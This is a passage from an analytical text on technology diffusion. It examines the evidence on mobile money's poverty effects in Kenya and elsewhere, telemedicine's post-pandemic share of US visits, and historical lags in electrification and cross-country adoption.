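Vodacom, which belongs to the same international group as Safaricom, launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010 with a local bank, Nedbank. It hoped for 10 million customers within three years, fell far short and closed the service in 2016. Lal and Sachdev (2015), cited by Suri and colleagues, compared five successful mobile money services with five less successful ones, including Vodacom's, and linked success to good relations with regulators, a strong agent network and a reliable, trusted phone company. South Africans also had less need for the service, because more than half of adults already had a bank account.

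Nigeria adopted mobile money slowly at first but later caught up somewhat. Around 2015 it had fewer mobile money agents than bank branches, and in 2021 only 9 per cent of adults had a mobile money account, compared with 67 per cent in Kenya. Regulators had meanwhile made it easier to become an agent and let companies other than banks take part. Storchi (2026) reports in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* that registered agents rose from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022. In a 2025 survey, 61 per cent of Nigerian men and 46 per cent of women had an account. A severe shortage of banknotes in early 2023 also pushed Nigerians towards digital payments, so the new rules were probably not the only cause of the growth.

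### The estimate of 194,000 households

In September 2008 the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack began surveying 3,000 randomly chosen households across most of Kenya. By their last survey in 2014, almost everyone had M-Pesa, so they could not usefully compare users with non-users. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), they instead compared households by the number of additional agents that had opened within a kilometre of each by 2010. They compared only households in the same location, an administrative area of about 3,000 households.

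This method works only if agents did not choose places that were going to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack argued that Safaricom had too many applications to select agents by local conditions, and that outside Nairobi it knew little about where applicants were.

In 2014, households that had gained more agents consumed more and were less likely to be in extreme poverty, which Suri and Jack defined as living on less than $1.25 per person a day. After they adjusted for households missing from the final survey, each additional agent lowered the chance of extreme poverty by about 0.7 percentage points. The average household had gained 4.7 agents, which implies a fall of about 3.3 points. For their national estimate, they assumed no effect in Nairobi or the north, or among 17 per cent of the remaining households, to allow for those they could not trace. They estimated that mobile money had lifted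 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of all households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved into business or sales as their main occupation.

One result in their supplementary tables raises doubts about this estimate. Households that gained more agents had higher consumption in 2014, but overall their consumption had not grown faster since the first survey. Only households headed by women showed faster growth. The benefits may already have begun by the first survey, when M-Pesa was 18 months old, or these households may have been better off before M-Pesa arrived. Suri and Jack looked for such a difference in rural data from 2007 and did not find one, but the margin of error was several times as large as the effect they later estimated.

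Places with many early M-Pesa agents later gained more bank agents and other financial services, so the estimate of 194,000 households also includes any that escaped poverty because of these later services.

### Six objections to the estimate

Development agencies quoted the poverty figure widely, much as campaigners quoted McKinsey's estimate for digital finance from the same year. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, raised six objections to the poverty figure. The two about method and displaced traders could change the figure, while the other four mostly concern how to interpret it.

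Bateman and colleagues argued that agents set up where customers have money, so prosperity may attract agents rather than result from them. Suri and Jack compared households within the same location, which removes differences between cities and the countryside but not between a busy market street and a quiet one nearby. They also tested whether 14 household characteristics from 2008 predicted where agents would multiply. Wealth did not, and the one that did, having a bank account, could easily have done so by chance. These tests weaken the objection without ruling it out. Bateman and colleagues were wrong to say that the study had no control group, because households that gained fewer agents served as one. Their concern about the sample was better founded, since the final analysis covered only about 1,600 of the original 3,000 households.

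They also argued that women who became traders took customers from existing traders. Losses among traders living near the same new agents would already have lowered the average gain, but losses among those living further away, in the comparison group, would have inflated the estimate, as the French jobseekers' losses would have in a conventional trial. Suri and Jack did not measure this displacement, and Bateman and colleagues did not estimate its size for M-Pesa.

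Business failure matters more for the claim about women's occupations. Bateman and colleagues cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 per cent of small businesses closed within a year. But Suri and Jack's estimate does not assume that the new businesses survived. Their survey could still include a woman whose shop had failed before 2014, and her lower consumption would reduce the estimated benefit of M-Pesa.

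Debt could have raised consumption temporarily. Safaricom's partner bank offers instant loans through M-Shwari, a service linked to M-Pesa, and Bateman and colleagues describe young Kenyans borrowing by phone to gamble. Suri and Jack found that households with more agents nearby had more savings, so borrowing is less likely to explain the result. But M-Shwari kept growing after their last survey, from about 10 million accounts in 2015 to more than 15 million a few years later, and they could not measure any later harm.

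Bateman and colleagues also pointed out that a quick transfer does little for people whose relatives have nothing to send. Suri and Jack had acknowledged that some of the extra consumption might come from transfers. A transfer can lift the recipient out of poverty, but it leaves the sender with less to spend. If the sender lived in Nairobi, which the later surveys left out, the results would not include that loss. The total gain to Kenyans could therefore be smaller than the gain to the surveyed households.

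Their remaining objection was that much of the profit goes abroad. In 2018 the British company Vodafone owned 40 per cent of Safaricom, Kenya's government owned 35 per cent, and mainly foreign investors held the rest. Safaricom made a record profit of 620 million dollars in 2019, though it also earns money from calls and data. These profits affect how the gains are split between Kenyans and foreign shareholders, but not the estimate, because Suri and Jack measured what households consumed after paying any fees.

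### Evidence on coping with shocks

There is stronger evidence that mobile money helps people through a crisis. In *Risk Sharing and Transaction Costs* (2014), Jack and Suri used their earlier surveys to study events such as job loss and crop failure. Households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7 per cent on average, while users did not significantly reduce theirs. Users received more money, and from more relatives and friends.

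Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, independently rewrote Jack and Suri's analysis and reached the same main results, which also held under several other statistical methods. Alinaghi could not obtain the data needed to reproduce the test for similar effects before M-Pesa existed. The replication confirms the original calculations, but it used the same households and did not examine the later poverty estimate.

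*Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (Batista and Vicente, 2018) reports a randomised trial in 102 rural areas of Mozambique that had no mobile money. In half of them, a phone company's mobile money business recruited agents, and campaigners showed people how to use the service. In the first year, 76 per cent of the people the campaigners approached made at least one transaction, but only a little over half did so in each of the next two years.

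A flood struck about two-thirds of the areas six months after the launch. Affected households in areas with mobile money spent about 44 per cent more than those in areas without it. Batista and Vicente think some of this went on medical costs and repairs, so the 44 per cent does not measure how much better off these households were. Families in areas with mobile money also reported less hunger. But households that had not suffered a shock did not consume significantly more, and the service did not increase total savings or the number of people running businesses. People invested less in farming, and more of them left to work elsewhere.

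In Bangladesh, Lee and colleagues trained rural families and their migrant relatives in the city to use mobile money. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* reports that migrants sent home 30 per cent more and that their families consumed 7.5 per cent more, borrowed less and saved more. The migrants' physical and emotional health got worse, apparently because they felt pressure to work longer hours, and a survey of the villages alone would not have detected this decline.

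The results from northern Uganda are harder to interpret. Wieser and colleagues studied what happened when mobile money agents came to randomly chosen areas. According to Suri and colleagues, the share of households with very low food security fell from 63 to 47 per cent, and self-employment outside farming rose from 3.4 to 6.4 per cent. But J-PAL reports that use of mobile money did not rise as expected, probably because few people had phones or received money from relatives. Existing users may have benefited from shorter trips to collect cash, but it is unclear whether this could explain such large changes.

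J-PAL's summary covers 28 randomised evaluations, including trials of savings accounts, wage payments, government transfers and loans. It says that mobile money reduces poverty, but the only national poverty figure it gives is Suri and Jack's, which did not come from a randomised trial. For Mozambique, it reports that household spending rose by 35 per cent in the first year and 24 per cent in the second, but does not mention that Batista and Vicente's working paper found significant gains only among households hit by a shock.

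### Surviving a crisis and leaving poverty

Better protection against shocks can reduce the number of poor people without raising anyone's average income. Suppose 100 households each live on $1.40 per person a day in four years out of five and $1.10 in the fifth, and that in any given year 20 of them are having their bad year and fall below the $1.25 poverty line. If every household sends 5 cents per person a day to others in good years and receives 20 cents in its bad year, all of them stay above the line. Ignoring fees, each household still averages $1.34 over the five years.

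Such transfers can prevent hunger and keep children in school. But a survey would find 20 fewer poor households, even though none of them could earn more. A household that normally lives on 90 cents would still be poor every year. Suri and Jack's estimate could include people who avoided a temporary fall into poverty and people who left it for good, and a single survey in 2014 cannot separate the two groups. Researchers would need to follow the same households through several good and bad years.

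Some trials give better evidence of lasting gains in earnings, but they offered more than transfers. In Mozambique, women with very small businesses received mobile savings accounts and training in financial management, and their profits nearly doubled over six years. In Uganda, Riley found that women's business profits rose by 15 per cent when a lender paid their loans into mobile money accounts instead of in cash. The accounts seem to have helped the women avoid sharing the money with their families.

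### Why most accounts are inactive

Storchi counted 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts worldwide in 2025. Customers used 593 million of them, or 25.7 per cent, in a given month. The share of account holders who were inactive may be smaller than three-quarters, because someone who has accounts with three companies and uses only one counts as one active account and two inactive ones. The trade body GSMA lists this in *Mobile money activity rates* as one reason for low activity in countries where mobile money is common. Other people use their accounts less than once a month. Over three months, 894 million accounts were active.

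Some accounts exist mainly because companies paid agents to open them. GSMA reports that the phone company MTN rewarded agents for each new account and found that many customers hardly used theirs. MTN then paid agents only after the new customers completed several transactions.

Surveys of people give a better picture of sustained use. Storchi reports the following percentages of all adults in 2025:

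| Country | Men with an account | Men who used one in the past month | Women with an account | Women who used one in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 97% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Ghana | 94% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 57% | 46% | 42% |
| Bangladesh | 48% | 40% | 24% | 14% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Egypt | 28% | 14% | 17% | 7% |

In Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, at least about nine in ten account holders had used mobile money in the past month. Measured by account rather than by account holder, the rate across sub-Saharan Africa was only 28 per cent. Low use is a more serious problem in Egypt, where at most half of account holders were active. In Pakistan, the larger problem is that most people, especially women, have no account.

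### Fees, loans and who earns from them

Phone companies, agents and sometimes governments earn money from mobile money. Almost 80 per cent of the providers in Storchi's survey made an operating profit in 2025. In June of that year, they earned an average of $1.75 per active account. Customer fees were the main source of income for more than two-thirds of them. Agents earn commissions, which grew a little more slowly than the companies' revenue.

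Customers may also pay more than the official fee. Annan found that agents in Ghana overcharged in 27 per cent of transactions, typically by more than half of the official fee, and that women were more likely to be overcharged. J-PAL reports that telling customers the correct prices and how to complain cut overcharging by 72 per cent. Ghana's government added a 1.5 per cent tax on electronic transfers in 2022, lowered it in 2023 and abolished it in 2025 after strong public opposition.

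Lending has become another source of income for providers. In 2024, 32 per cent of Kenyan adults borrowed through mobile money, including 25 per cent who had no other formal loan. The figure was 22 per cent in Uganda but only 6 per cent in Tanzania. Most providers that lend offer loans of up to 20 dollars, and borrowers typically must repay within a month or even a few weeks.

Mobile phone loans seem to help people cope with emergencies more than they raise incomes. In a non-randomised study in Kenya, people who could borrow by phone were 6 percentage points less likely to go without something after a shock, but they were no wealthier and consumed no more. In a randomised trial in Nigeria by Björkegren and colleagues, automatic loan approval improved people's sense of well-being but did not measurably change their income or spending. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found that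 62 per cent of borrowers failed to repay on time and that lenders charged higher late fees than they advertised.

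## Telemedicine: payment rules, clinical practice and patients' choices

Telemedicine usually depends on more people than mobile money does, where a customer can decide alone whether a transfer is worth the fee. An insurer has to pay for the remote visit, a clinician has to offer it and the patient has to prefer it to going in person. In spring 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic pushed all three towards remote care at once, and within weeks American use rose to levels that enthusiasts had hoped for since the 1990s.

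### The 250-billion-dollar estimate

In May 2020, McKinsey consultants estimated that up to 250 billion dollars a year of American health spending could move to virtual or partly virtual care. That was about 20 per cent of spending on office, outpatient and home care by commercial insurers and the two big public programmes, Medicare (mainly for people aged 65 and over) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). *Telehealth* (Bestsennyy, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reprinted the estimate with an update.

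The team started from insurance claims for 2018. They counted an office visit as suitable for video if the doctor had billed only for assessing the patient and managing the illness, and not for a test, injection or other procedure. On that basis, 24 per cent of office and outpatient visits could take place virtually. Another 9 per cent could be "near-virtual", with the patient going somewhere close to home for a blood test or vaccination. The rest of the money came from avoided emergency visits, home health services and drugs that patients could take at home instead of in a clinic.

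In the IPCC's terms, this is close to a technical potential. Bestsennyy and colleagues wrote that the shift was "not inevitable" and listed the changes it would need. But they also wrote that a 3-billion-dollar market could grow to 250 billion, and these figures aren't comparable. The 3 billion was the revenue of telehealth companies and left out much of what doctors charged, while the 250 billion was all spending on care that could move. The 250 billion isn't a gain either, because an insurer that pays for a video visit instead of an office visit has still spent the money. The only saving they quantified was 2 to 3 per cent of the cost of caring for chronically ill patients.

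By July 2021, telemedicine's share of office and outpatient visits had fallen from a peak of more than 32 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. Bestsennyy and colleagues described this as more than two-thirds of the 24 per cent of visits they had thought could be virtual. That is true of 17 per cent, but 13 per cent is only a little over half of 24. The American Hospital Association's *A Fresh Perspective on Where Telehealth Growth Will Settle* (2021) called the original estimate a "projection" and reported that much of it had already come true. The association was treating an estimate of what was possible as a forecast, and checking it while the pandemic was still keeping people away from clinics.

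### What happened after 2021

The most detailed later record comes from Penn Medicine, a health system around Philadelphia. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 million outpatient visits there. Telemedicine's share jumped from 1 per cent to 17 per cent in April 2020, then settled at 4 to 6 per cent from 2022. *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 411 million primary care visits to clinics that use software from the company Epic. Telehealth's share of these visits fell from just over 8 per cent in July 2022 to just under 6 per cent in October 2025.

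Other researchers get different numbers because they count different things. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) included telephone and electronic visits. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020-2023* (2026) used a national household survey. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covered only mental health care under traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly.

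| Source | Visits counted | Telemedicine's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Penn Medicine outpatient visits; video only | 4–6% in 2022–24 |
| Bartelt and colleagues | Primary care visits | Just under 6% in October 2025 |
| *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020-2023* | Office and outpatient visits nationally | About 4.5% in 2021–23 |
| Mafi and colleagues | Visits by insured adults; video, telephone and electronic | 9.8% across 2019–23 |
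| McBain and colleagues | Medicare mental health claims | 42.9% in 2021–23 |

None of these figures uses the same denominator as McKinsey's. Penn Medicine's leaves out telephone calls and includes visits with no recorded specialty, which make up about a third of the total and of which fewer than 1 in 200 took place by video. Excluding those visits raises the average for the whole period from 4.9 to 7.2 per cent. Mafi and colleagues' average combines 2019, when there was almost no telemedicine, with the peak of 2020. Even so, apart from mental health, every figure in the table is less than half of McKinsey's 24 per cent.

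The average share of visits conducted by telemedicine also depends on the mix of specialties. According to HealthDay (2026), James Lee and colleagues grouped specialties by how much they used telemedicine with Medicare patients. After the pandemic, telemedicine made up 5.3 per cent of visits in the lowest group, 9.1 per cent in the middle group and 43.8 per cent in the highest. A hospital with many surgeons will therefore report a lower share than one with many psychiatrists, even if each specialty uses telemedicine equally often in both.

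Counting people instead of visits makes telemedicine look more common. In the national household survey, about 12 per cent of Americans had at least one remote visit in a year. *Sociodemographic Determinants of Telemedicine Uptake Among Adults in the United States* cites other surveys in which 37 per cent of adults had one in 2021 and 43 per cent in 2022. The gap is too large to come from sampling error, so the surveys probably differ in what they count as telemedicine or in how well people remember it.

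### Payment and licensing

Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for telemedicine only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic or hospital to make the call. In 2020 the government let patients call from home anywhere in the country, covered telephone visits and paid the same rate as for office visits. In the first months, more than 40 per cent of Medicare outpatient visits were remote, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025).

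Congress made the new rules permanent for mental health care in 2021. It has extended the rest only temporarily, mostly because of concerns about cost, as Roll Call's *Doctors cancel telehealth appointments as Medicare coverage lapses* (2025) explains. One extension ran out on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Brown University researchers, cited by the business news site PYMNTS, compared the next 17 days with the previous three months. They found that telemedicine visits fell by 24 per cent in traditional Medicare and by 13 per cent in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run.

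Medicare's telehealth coverage lapsed again on 30 January 2026. A law signed four days later restored it, and the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* reports that coverage now runs until 31 December 2027. Payment for monitoring patients at home is uncertain too. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in 2029, two years later than planned, Medicare will stop paying for monitoring by outside companies. A clinic that buys equipment and reorganises its appointments cannot be sure that Medicare will still pay for the service a few years later.

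The drop in October 2025 is good evidence that payment affects use. The drop may understate the effect of a permanent cut, since mental health visits stayed covered and some clinicians probably expected Congress to pay them retrospectively. The level of payment also matters. In McKinsey's 2021 survey, 54 per cent of doctors said they would not offer virtual care if it paid 15 per cent less than an in-person visit.

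But payment rules do not explain why use fell after the pandemic. Telemedicine's share of primary care in Epic's data fell by about 30 per cent, and Medicare's wider coverage was in force for almost all of that period. Japan also relaxed its rules in April 2020, but by the 2022 financial year telemedicine's share was still only 1.37 per cent in the prefectures that used it more and 0.89 per cent in the others, according to *Impact of Telemedicine on Health Expenditures During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Japan*.

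Licensing also limits use. American states license their own doctors, and insurers generally require the patient to be in the same state as the doctor during the call. Someone who lives across a state line from her specialist can drive to the clinic but may not be able to have a video appointment at home. *ATA Action Launches Cross-State Care Coalition* (Pennic, 2026) describes a new campaign by a telemedicine lobby group and Johns Hopkins for federal legislation to change this.

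### Examinations, schedules and habits

Some conditions suit a video call much better than others. *Episode Charges and Subsequent Visits After Telemedicine vs In-Person Care* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ten conditions that Penn Medicine often treated remotely in early 2024. Doctors saw 67 per cent of COVID-19 patients by video, and about a third of patients with anxiety, depression or sleep disorders. The share was 10 per cent for coughs and other respiratory symptoms, and 4 per cent for abnormal findings that still needed a diagnosis.

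Clinical need does not explain all of the variation. In their study of trends, Zhang and colleagues explain that Penn Medicine's scheduling software automatically booked some types of appointment in the clinic, including routine check-ups for chronic illness. Some clinicians also resisted video for visits that suited it well. For both reasons, some patients were not offered the choice of a remote appointment.

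Many patients may not have wanted video visits. In McKinsey's 2020 surveys, 76 per cent of consumers said they were likely to use telemedicine in future, but only 46 per cent were using it at the height of the pandemic. A 2023 study by Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues, cited by Brown University School of Public Health, found that patients and doctors had good experiences of video visits but preferred to meet in person in future.

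### Greenhalgh's framework

Health researchers had seen remote care stall long before the pandemic. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit in Norway, a large, thinly populated country whose government strongly supported telemedicine. Three-quarters of hospitals had adopted it in principle, but in 2013 they used it for fewer than 1 per cent of consultations in the specialties concerned.

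To explain such results, Greenhalgh and colleagues followed six technology programmes in British health and social care for up to three years. They combined what they saw with earlier research to produce a framework called NASSS, which stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. It covers seven areas in which a programme can be simple, complicated or complex. The table gives examples from the two ends of the scale:

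| Area | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Predictable and well understood | High-risk or unpredictable |
| Technology | Dependable and works on its own | Depends on other systems; hard to replace if the supplier withdraws |
| Value | Clear benefit to patients and profit for the developer | Benefit or profit in serious doubt |
| Users | Staff keep their roles and patients need do nothing new | Staff fear for their roles or patients must make difficult judgements |
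| Organisation | Spare resources and little change to routines | Severe shortages and conflicting routines |
| Wider context | Payment and regulation already in place | Unresolved legal or payment problems |
| Change over time | Staff can adapt the service | Rigid plans prevent adaptation |

Complicated programmes were hard to establish but sometimes succeeded, while those that were complex in several areas "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". One of the six programmes offered video consultations in four clinics. Clinics for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery patients eventually held about 20 per cent of their follow-up appointments by video. The clinic for pregnant women with diabetes stopped using video because patients usually saw several specialists in one visit and carried their own paper notes. A heart failure service put video consultations on hold because its nurses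 wanted to check heart rhythms and swollen legs themselves.

Support also affected uptake. A software company built a website to help families organise a relative's care and assumed nobody would need training. Fewer than five families ever used it actively. A carers' charity developed an app for the same purpose, offered a helpdesk and invited families to join. More than 1,000 were using it when the study was published. Managers often underestimated this work, and their forecasts of users and savings were usually too optimistic.

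The framework fits the American record well. Talking therapy is simple in most of the seven areas once insurers pay for it, whereas heart failure is still unpredictable whatever the payment rules. But Greenhalgh and colleagues developed the framework from these same cases, so this fit is not an independent test. The framework also has no formula for combining the seven areas, so two people could apply it to a new programme and reach different forecasts.

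### Who uses telemedicine

Zhang and colleagues compared the odds that a visit at Penn Medicine was by video, adjusting for illness, insurance, specialty and other differences between patients. The odds were 53 per cent lower for patients aged 65 and over than for those under 40. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18 per cent lower for Asian patients, 12 per cent lower for Black patients and 6 per cent lower for Hispanic patients. But they were 42 per cent higher for patients who lived at least 15 miles away than for those within 5 miles, and 6 per cent higher for patients from low-income areas than for those from middle-income areas.

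Some of these differences depend on the adjustment. In the raw figures, Hispanic patients used video slightly more than white patients (5.3 per cent of visits against 5.0), and people from the richest areas used it slightly more than those from the poorest (5.1 per cent against 4.9). The raw figures describe who actually receives remote care, while the adjusted ones help to show whether income or ethnicity matters among otherwise similar patients.

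Bartelt and colleagues found that, nationally, patients in metropolitan areas used telemedicine for primary care about twice as often as those in small towns and the countryside. This and the Penn Medicine result for distance can both be true, since many people who live 15 miles from a Philadelphia hospital are in suburbs with good internet connections and doctors who offer video. People who spoke Chinese, Portuguese, Russian, Persian or Spanish also used telemedicine considerably more than English speakers. Bartelt and colleagues did not adjust for where people lived, so part of that difference may come from immigrants settling in cities.

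Disabled people rely on telemedicine more than most. In early 2025, nearly 30 per cent of people who qualified for Medicare through disability had a remote visit within three months, compared with about 11 per cent of other beneficiaries, according to Roll Call. So the lapse in coverage that autumn affected them most.

### Effects on visits, spending and health

There is little sign that easier appointments have led people to make more of them, though Congress has hesitated partly out of concern that they might. Lee and colleagues found that total visits by Medicare patients fell after the pandemic in all three groups of specialties, and fell most in the group that used telemedicine most. McBain and colleagues found that the total number of Medicare mental health claims stayed about the same, so remote visits seem mostly to have replaced in-person ones.

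The effect on spending is less certain. Mafi and colleagues compared changes since 2019 in the fifth of American hospital regions that used telemedicine most in 2020 and the fifth that used it least. Among 3 million adults, spending rose 0.5 per cent less in the high-use regions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher. Mafi and colleagues concluded that continued coverage was unlikely to raise spending much in the near term, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial rise or a substantial saving.

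Zhang and colleagues matched about 27,500 video visits at Penn Medicine with 72,500 similar in-person visits and added up the charges for tests, procedures and other services around each one. The charges averaged 97 dollars for video visits and 509 dollars for in-person visits, and video patients had 23 per cent fewer further visits in the next 30 days. Matching cannot correct for everything a doctor knows about a patient, and doctors are likely to ask patients who need tests to come in person. The totals also include charges from the seven days before the visit, which the visit could not have caused. Some of the 412-dollar gap therefore reflects which patients had video visits.

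According to McBain and colleagues' figures, monthly Medicare spending on mental health care rose from 71,109 to 87,792 dollars per 10,000 people after adjusting for inflation. That is an increase of 23 per cent, although their text gives 11 per cent. Telemedicine may not have caused all of the increase, because spending on in-person visits also rose, even though the number of those visits fell by about 40 per cent.

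None of these studies measured whether patients got healthier. Mafi and colleagues cite research suggesting that remote care for chronic illness is about as good as care in person, but may be less efficient for problems such as a painful joint that a doctor needs to examine. Randomised trials have had similar results. *Interactive Telemedicine* (Gerd Flodgren and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 93 of them and found similar death rates among heart failure patients with and without telemedicine, and somewhat better control of blood sugar among people with diabetes. Many of those trials added remote monitoring to normal care, so they are weaker evidence on replacing an office visit with a video call.

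### India and Rwanda

Where doctors are scarce, the net effect could be much larger, because a remote visit may reach a patient who would otherwise have seen no doctor. India's health ministry launched a free national service, eSanjeevani, in 2019 and had counted more than 100 million consultations by early 2023. Most patients go to a local health centre, where a health worker examines them and connects them to a doctor elsewhere. The centre supplies the device, the internet connection and someone who can take a blood pressure reading, complements that many poorer patients lack. The ministry's count measures uptake, but not how many patients recovered sooner or would otherwise have gone without a doctor.

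Rwanda relied for telemedicine on Babylon, a private British company known for its AI symptom checker. Its Rwandan service, Babyl, worked on basic phones, and the national health insurance scheme agreed to cover it. More than two million people registered. Babyl had solved the problems of access, payment and uptake that hold telemedicine back elsewhere, but it closed in 2023 when Babylon collapsed. Greenhalgh and colleagues had listed dependence on a single supplier among the risks to a programme's survival.

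### Whether a low share is a failure

American telemedicine has fallen far short of McKinsey's 24 per cent, but that figure counts every visit that could take place by video, including those that would gain the patient nothing. Suppose that 24 visits in every 100 could move to video, and that four of them would each save the patient 100 dollars' worth of travel and time, ten would save 10 dollars each and the other ten would save nothing. If only the first four moved, patients would get 80 per cent of the possible gain from a sixth of the possible visits.

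Some evidence suggests that the visits that moved online are the more valuable ones. Telemedicine use has stayed high in mental health care, where a physical examination seldom matters, and at Penn Medicine it is higher among people who live far away. Overall use fell while Medicare was still paying for it, which suggests that many patients and doctors went back to the clinic because they preferred it.

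However, the share is probably too low in some places. Rural patients have the longest journeys but use telemedicine about half as often as people in cities, and Penn Medicine's researchers thought its scheduling rules and reluctant clinicians were holding use down. A sensible forecaster in 2020 would have expected a share well below 24 per cent for most specialties, but a share that low is harder to defend for patients who drive a long way to a ten-minute check-up.

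## Delays and unequal spread between countries

A low share after a few years, such as telemedicine's, does not rule out large gains later. The electric motor is the classic example. American factories first used one in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

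### What factories had to rebuild

In the early 1880s a typical factory ran on one steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, which drove the machines through leather belts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout would have suited the work better.

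At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. In the last stage, known as "unit drive", they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor, brought savings well beyond energy. Without heavy shafts overhead, companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. But a company usually needed a new factory to get these benefits, and it made little sense to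 scrap an old one that still worked. Factories also needed cheap electricity, and its real price fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large power stations and regional networks.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, 11 per cent in 1904, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the 1920s.

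Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a cause that most factories shared.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the productivity surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other, so not all of the surge can be counted as a gain from electricity. Most of the evidence also compares industries, not individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification*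 (2025) explains that the destruction of census records made it hard to measure electricity's effect on individual plants.

David used the history to argue that it was too early, around 1990, to call computers a disappointment. He did not conclude that they were bound to follow the same path. He also described a bias he called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts see a distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead. This bias would explain the first half of Amara's law, that forecasts are too high in the short run, but not the second half, that they are too low in the long run.

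### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding takes time and distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and for one year ten of them stop production work to redesign its procedures around new software. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The accounts leave out the new procedures, although the company has in effect invested 10 units' worth of work in them. The next year the ten workers return to production, the new procedures add 2 units, and output reaches 102. Measured productivity rises by 13 per cent. If 2 units a year is an ordinary return on such an investment, true productivity did not change in either year.

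*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this pattern for general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computing. Official figures understate productivity growth while companies make these hidden investments and overstate it when the investments pay off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then adjusted American data for hidden investment linked to research, software and computer hardware. Their measure of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware, and the effect of AI was small but growing.

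These adjustments are uncertain because nobody records the investment directly. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred it largely from what investors pay for companies that own a lot of software or do a lot of research. But investors may also value these companies highly because they face little competition, which would make the adjustments too large.

Other evidence also points to this hidden spending. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. He also cites research in which computers seemed to earn companies implausibly high returns. Most of the excess disappeared once researchers allowed for the skilled staff, training and reorganisation that came with the computers.

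The J-curve can explain a decade of disappointing productivity growth only if companies are investing in retraining and reorganisation. Productivity figures alone cannot show whether they are, because growth would also be weak if the technology had little to offer. A forecaster who expects a late surge should therefore have evidence of these investments.

### When technologies reach poorer countries

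Delays are much longer across countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags for 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country.

Old records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. The tonnage of a country's steamships, for example, rises steeply soon after they arrive and then more slowly, so if the curve is still steep, adoption was probably recent. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships 25 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788, Argentina 80 years after it, Japan 113 and Nigeria 171.

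The average lag was 47 years in this draft and 45 in the published version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend began long before digital technology. In Comin and Hobijn's model, differences in lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

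Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but they discarded about a third of the results as imprecise or implausible, such as estimates that put adoption more than ten years before the invention. The technologies they studied became important worldwide, so their average shows how long successful technologies took to be adopted. A forecaster who applies that average to a new technology assumes that the new technology will succeed too.

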